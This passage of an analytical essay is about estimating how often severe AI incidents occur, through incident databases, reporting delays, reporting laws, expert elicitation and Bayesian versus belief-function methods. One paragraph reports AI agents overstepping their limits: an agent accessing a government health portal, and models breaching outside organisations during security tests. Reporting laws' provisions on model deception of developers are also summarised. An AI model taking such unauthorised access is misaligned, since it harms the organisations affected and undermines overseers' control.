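If an insurer took one of these figures as the growth rate of the hazard and started from a 1% yearly rate of billion-dollar incidents, the estimated chance of at least one within five years would be about 10% with the lowest figure and 19% with the highest. A constant hazard would give 5%. Eling warns against reading the figures as actuarial loss estimates because, he says, the growth reflects reporting, wider adoption of AI and changes in database coverage as well as risk.

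Comparisons within a database have the same problem. In the OECD's data, Eling found that the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. That rate is per reported incident, not per hour of use, so it doesn't show that supervision halves the danger. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Over a similar period, incidents involving video, voice and image generators grew to about half of the total. The share of failures could have fallen simply because deepfakes and scams increased, even if AI systems failed as often as before.

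A forecast published in November 2025 extrapolates the AIID's yearly totals with a Poisson regression whose trend can change in 2021. Its median estimate rises about 44% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030. The 90% range for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

The forecasters tested the model by predicting each of three past years from the years before it. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents for 2022 to 2024, and the totals in their data were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was smaller than that of a simple rule based on recent growth, although the simple rule was closer in two of the three years. The 90% ranges contained all three totals, but the forecasters had chosen their width using those same years. Even if they had chosen the width without using those years, three successes would be weak evidence, because ranges that contain a year's total only 75% of the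 time would contain all three totals 42% of the time.

The totals also keep changing. The forecasters had 215 incidents for 2024, but later MIT figures quoted by IT-Online were 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025. The two sources may have selected entries differently. If they didn't, the 2024 total grew by 43% after the forecasters collected their data, and their forecast for 2025 was a third too low.

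The model also prevents the predicted number in any category from falling, so it couldn't have forecast a decline. Such assumptions can change a forecast a lot. When Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard models to the same deepfake counts, they got forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Incidents that surface late

Recent years can look safer than they were because incidents take time to become public. Someone has to notice the incident, the company or a victim has to disclose it, a journalist has to report it, and an editor has to add it to a database.

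The delay between an incident and news reports of it varies greatly by type. Abraham and colleagues found that news reports on autonomous vehicles appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and 97.7% of incidents surfaced within four months. These figures do not include the time editors take to add an entry. They also tend to understate the delay, because an incident from last year that will surface next year is not yet in the data.

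Reports of serious failures at the largest AI companies can also come months late. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 84 days later. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Google also disclosed a breach during testing months after it happened. These events did not necessarily cause large losses, but an analyst of severe incidents would want to include them, at least as near misses, and for months no public database could have included them.

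The table shows how such delays affect the latest year's count, assuming that every incident takes the same time to surface and that an analyst counts this year's incidents on 31 December. It compares that count with the complete count for the previous year.

| True change in incidents | Apparent change, 84-day delay | Apparent change, four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 23% fall | 33% fall |
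| Doubling | 41% rise | 17% rise |

Reporting delays make a steady hazard appear to fall and a doubling hazard appear to grow only modestly. They hide a larger share of the year's incidents when the hazard is growing, because more of those incidents happen late in the year.

The usual correction for reporting delays, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of incidents expected to have been reported by now. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the deepfake count for the latest month by as much as five. This can work for common incidents with a stable delay, but the recent count of severe incidents is usually zero, and the correction leaves a zero unchanged.

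The analyst can instead leave out exposure too recent for its incidents to have surfaced. In the earlier example, where AI use doubles every year, the ten-year record equaled about two years of use at the current level. If incidents take four months to surface, the analyst drops the last third of the final year, which contains about 41% of that year's use, and about 1.6 years remain. After ten years without a recorded severe incident, the 95% upper bound on the current rate rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 a year.

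### Data that would separate the three factors

Mandatory reporting would bring the probability that an incident is reported closer to one, and data on use would measure exposure. An analyst with both could calculate the incident rate by dividing the number of reported incidents by the amount of use. The California vehicle data are valuable because they allow this calculation, and nothing comparable exists for chatbots or agents.

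A legal duty to report incidents can't reveal those that nobody notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that developers and companies using their models may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many people, and must then rely on those affected to report them.

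An analyst can estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists. Suppose a regulator's list has 60 incidents and a press database has 40, of which 24 are also on the regulator's list. The press database therefore contains 40% of the regulator's incidents. If the lists are independent, it also contains about 40% of all incidents, so the true total is about 100. The AIID and the OECD monitor are unsuitable for this because both rely on news reports. An incident in one is more likely to be in the other, so the estimated total would be too low.

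When nobody has measured exposure directly, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, such as a census and a survey of how many people encounter scams. If no such sources exist, they would ask experts for a range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, they recommend giving no estimate. This would rule out many claims about whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, but it is better than treating a rising count of incidents as evidence that it is.

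Records of near misses would also help, because near misses happen more often than severe incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting such records for AI, although established high-risk industries collect them routinely. CSIS proposes a federal AI incident database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. However, the number of reports also depends on how likely each near miss is to be reported. A company that encourages its staff to report problems could therefore appear more dangerous than one that punishes them for it.

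Estimates of incident rates also depend on what the reports contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators have access to logs of what an agent did, documents on how its developer built it, and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack these records because companies disclose them voluntarily, if at all. With them, an analyst could tell whether ten losses came from one shared fault or ten separate ones, and assign each loss to the right kind of use before calculating a rate.

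### What reporting laws collect

The EU AI Act has the broadest current reporting duty. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. The definition excludes near misses.

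These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk and to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities and that no authority is required to combine them. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so few reports on those systems may arrive before then.

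Under California's law, SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report four kinds of event:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk

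The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The last category is unusual because it can include events that have not yet harmed anyone. But an agent that enters a government portal without injuring anyone would not count as a loss of control under this definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which would have been much better for estimating return periods. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the final law nor California's requires public disclosure of reports, and only these two states and the EU had mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026.

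Regulators could make these reporting duties more useful by publishing the number of reports in each category every year, including zeros. A year with no reports under an enforced legal duty is better evidence of a low hazard than a year with no news stories. The counts would still cover only the companies and harms included in the law, so a fraud or accident involving an ordinary business system could cause a billion-dollar loss without appearing in California's figures.

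## Whether expert judgement improves the estimate, and how to combine it

Better reporting would make the record of AI incidents more complete, but the record would still be short and would not show how the hazard will change. Experts can help with these two problems only if they know something that the record lacks. The analyst also needs a rule for combining their judgement with the data, and the choice of rule can change the estimate as much as the judgement itself does.

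### Seven experts on the Meuse

In July 2021 the river Meuse reached the highest flow ever measured at Borgharen, near where it enters the Netherlands. The Dutch set flood defences using a model called GRADE, which rearranges historical weather into very long artificial records. None of the 50,000 years of summer flows it had generated exceeded that level.

Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, examined whether experts could improve estimates of such floods. A year after the flood, seven specialists spent a day estimating the flows that each of ten tributaries exceeds on average once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years. They gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each flow. They had maps, rainfall statistics and soil data, but not the measured flows.

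The study used a method developed by Roger Cooke, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The 10-year flows served as the test, because measurements give a fairly reliable answer to them. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. With these expected shares written as p_i, the actual shares as s_i and the number of questions as N, the analyst calculates

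2N × Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

The expert's "statistical accuracy" is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. For the best expert on the Meuse, the shares were 10%, 50%, 40% and 0%, which gives a result of 1.5 and an accuracy of 0.68. An expert whose shares were 0%, 20%, 30% and 50% would have an accuracy of about 0.0006. The analyst calculates the expert's weight by multiplying the accuracy by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

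Only two of the seven experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual cut-off, and the lowest score was about 0.00000002. Most of the seven underestimated the flows and gave ranges that were too narrow. Cooke's method therefore gave almost all the weight to two experts. But a simple average of all seven was also well calibrated and only slightly less informative, so the weighting gained little here. Rongen and colleagues cite a comparison across other expert panels in which weighting by performance produced more informative answers without reducing accuracy.

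The researchers then fitted generalized extreme value distributions to the measurements alone, to the experts' estimates alone, and to both. With measurements alone, the 95% range for the 1,000-year flow at Borgharen ran from 4,000 to about 9,000 cubic metres a second. A flow of 4,000 would probably flood long stretches of the Dutch province of Limburg, and above 6,000, flooding upstream would make the study's river model unreliable. The experts' estimates alone gave a plausible median but a very wide range, even for ordinary floods that the measurements describe well. The combined fit matched past floods and narrowed the range for the 1,000-year flow. Its median was close to GRADE's.

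The experts therefore made the estimate more precise, but nobody knows whether they made it more accurate. Their agreement with GRADE is weak evidence of accuracy, because they knew GRADE's results and GRADE had missed the 2021 flood. The test questions were also about 10-year flows, and skill at estimating those may not extend to 1,000-year flows. Of the two best experts, one put the 1,000-year flow at twice the 10-year flow on every tributary, while the other's ratios ranged from 1.6 to 7.0.

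The Meuse study also limited the shape parameter ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5, based on experience with rivers and rainfall. An analyst who copied this limit for AI losses would exclude every value of ξ found in the fits to cyber losses.

### When the experts disagree

Experts can also make an estimate less certain. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used Cooke's method with 22 experts. For 2°C of warming, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 95th percentile of 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. The uncertainty was substantially larger than in a similar exercise published in 2013, although ice-sheet models had improved. The experts had learned of new processes that might speed up or slow down ice loss.

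The experts in the study also estimated tail dependence, such as how likely one process is to exceed its 95th percentile when another exceeds its own. Including these answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%. An insurer could similarly ask experts how likely one AI provider's customers are to have an exceptionally bad year when another provider's customers have one.

Pooling can hide how far experts disagree. The 2013 exercise gave a 95th percentile of 84 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, De Vries and van de Wal (2015) objected that the experts' opinions had diverged strongly and that the published analysis had largely not discussed this. They reanalysed the same answers with a method that tracks consensus and gives outliers less influence, and got 53 cm. They also found that the 84 cm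 depended on assumptions about the shape and minimum of the distributions, neither of which the experts had been asked about.

The lower figure isn't necessarily better. An outlier may be overconfident, or may be the only person to have noticed a real danger, and we can't tell which from the consensus. But de Vries and van de Wal are right that a single pooled figure hides a choice. Suppose one expert gives a billion-dollar AI incident a return period of 50 years and another gives it 5,000. Averaging their yearly rates gives a return period of 99 years, while averaging their return periods gives 2,525 years. An analyst who reports either average should also report the two original answers.

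### What is known about experts on AI

The best evidence on the accuracy of AI experts concerns their forecasts of AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record. In 2026 it said that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

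The same experts don't necessarily underestimate the hazard of severe incidents. A benchmark score depends only on the model and the test, while the hazard also depends on use, safeguards and attackers. Greater capability can raise or lower the hazard, so an expert who predicts benchmark scores perfectly could still be wrong about losses.

No one appears to have published scored expert forecasts of severe AI incidents. The forecast of yearly totals in the AI Incident Database was tested against past years, but it came from a statistical model and counted reports of every severity. Scoring forecasts of billion-dollar incidents directly would take decades, so Cooke's method would need test questions whose answers analysts can check soon. For example, experts could estimate how many automated-driving crashes companies will report next quarter, how many AI-related claims above $1 million an insurer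 received last year, or how often agents break into a protected system during a test.

Such questions would at least identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, as most experts' ranges were on the Meuse. They would be less useful for choosing between two well-calibrated experts who extrapolate differently. An expert could also do well on questions about reported incidents by knowing how journalists and regulators work, without knowing much about the hazard.

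### Asking about return levels

In the usual Bayesian approach, the experts' opinion supplies the prior distribution, which the analyst multiplies by the likelihood of the data. Few people have any feeling for ξ, the shape parameter of a tail model. Rongen and colleagues explain that Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn recommended in 1996 that analysts ask about quantities on a scale the expert knows. For example, an expert who can't give a value for ξ may still have a view on the 100-year loss.

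For each combination of σ and ξ, the analyst calculates the 100-year loss it implies, finds how probable the experts consider that loss, and multiplies that probability by the likelihood of the recorded losses. If experts give several return levels, their errors tend to be related, since someone who sets the 10-year level too high will probably also set the 1,000-year level too high. Some analysts therefore ask for the 10-year level and then for the increases from 10 to 100 years and from 100 to 1,000 years.

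From the invented record of 40 AI losses above $10 million alone, the 95% range for the 100-year loss is about $280 million to $25 billion. Suppose the experts' median is $2 billion, and they are 90% sure that the loss is between $500 million and $8 billion. If the logarithm of the loss roughly follows a normal distribution in both estimates, combining them gives a 95% range of about $550 million to $7.9 billion. Adding the experts' judgement reduces the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom from about 90 to 14.

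The experts supply about two thirds of the information in that result. If they are overconfident and their range should be twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the combined range becomes about $340 million to $14 billion. The result depends heavily on how well calibrated the experts are, which nobody has measured for AI losses.

### One incident, one probability

The example of one severe incident in ten years shows how the Bayesian answer differs from belief functions. With a flat prior, which treats every yearly rate as equally likely before the data, the probability that the past rate λ was above a is

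P(λ > a) = (1 + 10a) × e^(−10a)

The experts put weight 0.7 on the rate growing by a factor of 2 to 5, and weight 0.3 on a factor of 1 to 20. The Bayesian analyst replaces these ranges with single multipliers of 3 and 4, which are roughly the geometric means of their endpoints. Next year's rate then exceeds 0.1 if the past rate was above 0.033 (with a multiplier of 3) or 0.025 (with a multiplier of 4). The probabilities of these are 0.955 and 0.974, and their weighted average is 0.96. The same steps give a probability of 0.19 that next year's rate exceeds 1.

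The last column of the table uses another common prior, which is flat in the logarithm of the rate. It assigns the same probability to a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 as to one between 0.1 and 1.

| Next year's rate exceeds | Belief and plausibility | Probability, flat prior | Probability, log-flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 0.12 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1 a year | 0 and 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

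The Bayesian probabilities all lie between belief and plausibility. They are more precise because the analyst assumed a prior for the past rate and an exact multiplier in place of each range. Neither assumption comes from the record or the experts. A prior that treats every return period as equally likely would give no answer unless the analyst also set a maximum return period.

These assumptions can determine a decision. With the flat prior, the expected number of incidents next year is 0.66. If each incident costs $1 billion, a $200 million safeguard that halves the rate is worth buying, because it reduces the expected total cost, including the safeguard, from $660 million to $530 million. With the log-flat prior, the expected number is 0.33, and the safeguard raises the expected total cost from $330 million to $365 million. A regulator who saw only one of these calculations would have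 no reason to suspect that the decision depended on the prior.

A careful Bayesian would try both priors and both ends of each expert range. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.1 then lies between 0.53 and 0.99, and the probability that it exceeds 1 lies between 0.005 and 0.56. These ranges are narrower than those from belief functions, partly because they include only two priors, but they support much the same conclusion and may be easier for a regulator to understand.

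### Objections to belief functions

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule discards 99.99% of the combined mass and gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

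Defenders can reply that the problem lies in the doctors' numbers. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, so if both are completely reliable, only the tumour remains possible. Multiplying the same numbers as probabilities would give the same result. Denœux stresses that belief functions agree with probability theory when they start from the same information. Discounting also removes most of the problem. If there is a 10% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, the belief is 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, with the remaining 0.05 uncommitted.

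This reply is persuasive, but it requires the analyst to discount experts before combining them. If two experts give non-overlapping ranges for a return period and the analyst treats both as fully reliable, Dempster's rule gives no result. The analyst can at least detect such cases from the conflict measure K. K is 0.9999 for the two doctors, which should lead an analyst to ask why they disagree before using any rule.

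Independence is a harder requirement for AI experts to meet. Suppose five experts have each read the same report, and each supports "the hazard rate is above 0.1" with mass 0.6, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.4^5, or 0.99. If the report is their only evidence, the belief should still be 0.6. A Bayesian who multiplied five likelihoods from the same report would also count it five times. Cooke's method avoids this because it averages opinions, so five identical opinions leave the result unchanged. An analyst using belief functions can also average the experts' masses, then treat the average as one piece of evidence to combine with the record.

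Critics can also object that a degree of belief guarantees little about how often it will be wrong. Someone who acts on many claims with a belief of 0.95 might hope to act on false ones at most 5% of the time. The likelihood-based method achieves this in large samples for claims about a single quantity, such as the 100-year loss, because it gives a false claim a belief of 0.95 or more at most about 1.4% of the time. For claims about three parameters at once, the figure can reach 11%. There is no general guarantee when the record is short.

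Finally, the intervals may be too wide to act on. Supporters reply that the width is useful because it shows how little the evidence can determine. The decision rules for such intervals require the decision-maker to choose how cautious to be, but a Bayesian makes a similar choice when selecting a prior, and that choice is easier to overlook.

### False confidence

Supporters of belief functions have their own objection to ordinary probabilities, which *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) illustrates with satellite collisions. Operators estimate the paths of two satellites from imperfect tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. Once the data are poor enough, making them worse lowers that probability, because the possible positions spread over a larger area and a smaller share of them leads to a collision. If the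 uncertainty in the distance is ten times the combined size of the satellites, the calculation always gives at least a 99.5% probability that they are safe, even when they are about to collide.

A low alarm threshold doesn't fully solve this. A NASA team treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. With uncertainty 10 times the satellites' size, this threshold catches about 91% of impending collisions. At 20 times, it catches 65%, and above about 34 times it catches none.

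Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. Poor data should give little support to "they will collide", but additivity then forces strong support for "they will not". They prove that for nearly any continuous probability distribution inferred from data, some false claim will very probably receive a high probability. Their proof uses a range around the true value that is so small that it receives little probability. The claim that the value lies outside this range is false, but it therefore receives a high probability.

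Ten years without a severe AI incident can have a similar effect. The table shows the support for two opposite claims about the hazard rate, assuming the rate was constant. The log-flat prior needs a lowest possible rate, which is set here at one incident in a million years.

| Method | Rate is below 0.04 a year | Rate is above 0.04 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Log-flat prior | 0.94 | 0.06 |
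| Likelihood-based belief | 0.33 | 0 |

If the true rate is 0.05 per year, there is a 61% chance of ten years without an incident, and after such a record the log-flat prior assigns probability 0.94 to the false claim that the rate is below 0.04. If the true rate is 0.001, the chance of an empty record is 99%, and the flat prior then assigns probability 0.67 to the false claim that the rate is above 0.04. The belief function avoids both errors because it can leave support uncommitted.

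Other statisticians dispute how general the problem is. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) associate it with using a vague prior on one quantity when the analyst cares about a non-linear function of it, such as the distance between two satellites. They recommend confidence distributions, which look like Bayesian distributions but have guaranteed error rates in repeated use. In their example, two satellites are just barely on a collision course, but noisy data make them appear further apart. The Bayesian calculation gives a collision a probability of about 5%, and the confidence distribution gives it 22%.

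In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply that this guarantee covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". When the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution can still strongly support the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They propose keeping the error guarantee but turning the result into a belief function based on nested intervals. Balch and colleagues had already warned that giving up additivity is not enough, because a slightly non-additive belief function would have almost the same problem.

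A Bayesian can answer that the theorem addresses the wrong question, namely how often the data will mislead for a fixed true value. A satellite operator faces thousands of encounters, nearly all harmless. If the prior matches how often satellites come that close, then 99.5% of all the encounters rated 99.5% safe will be safe. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) is critical of default priors, but it too finds no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

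Many of the false claims covered by the theorem also have no practical interest. If a return period is exactly 100 years, "it is not between 99.9 and 100.1 years" is false, but giving that claim a high probability would mislead nobody. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the more extreme cases typically involve non-linear functions of several parameters. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, acknowledges that the original theorem shows only that affected claims exist, and identifies a class of non-linear claims that are affected. A return level is a non-linear function of λ, σ and ξ, so an analyst who uses a vague prior should check the method by simulating records from known hazards and counting how often it strongly supports a false claim.

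Bayesian estimation works well where past cases can supply the prior, as they might for satellites. For severe AI incidents, nobody has a set of comparable technologies with known hazard rates. A prior from experts may still be the best available, but its error rate is unknown.
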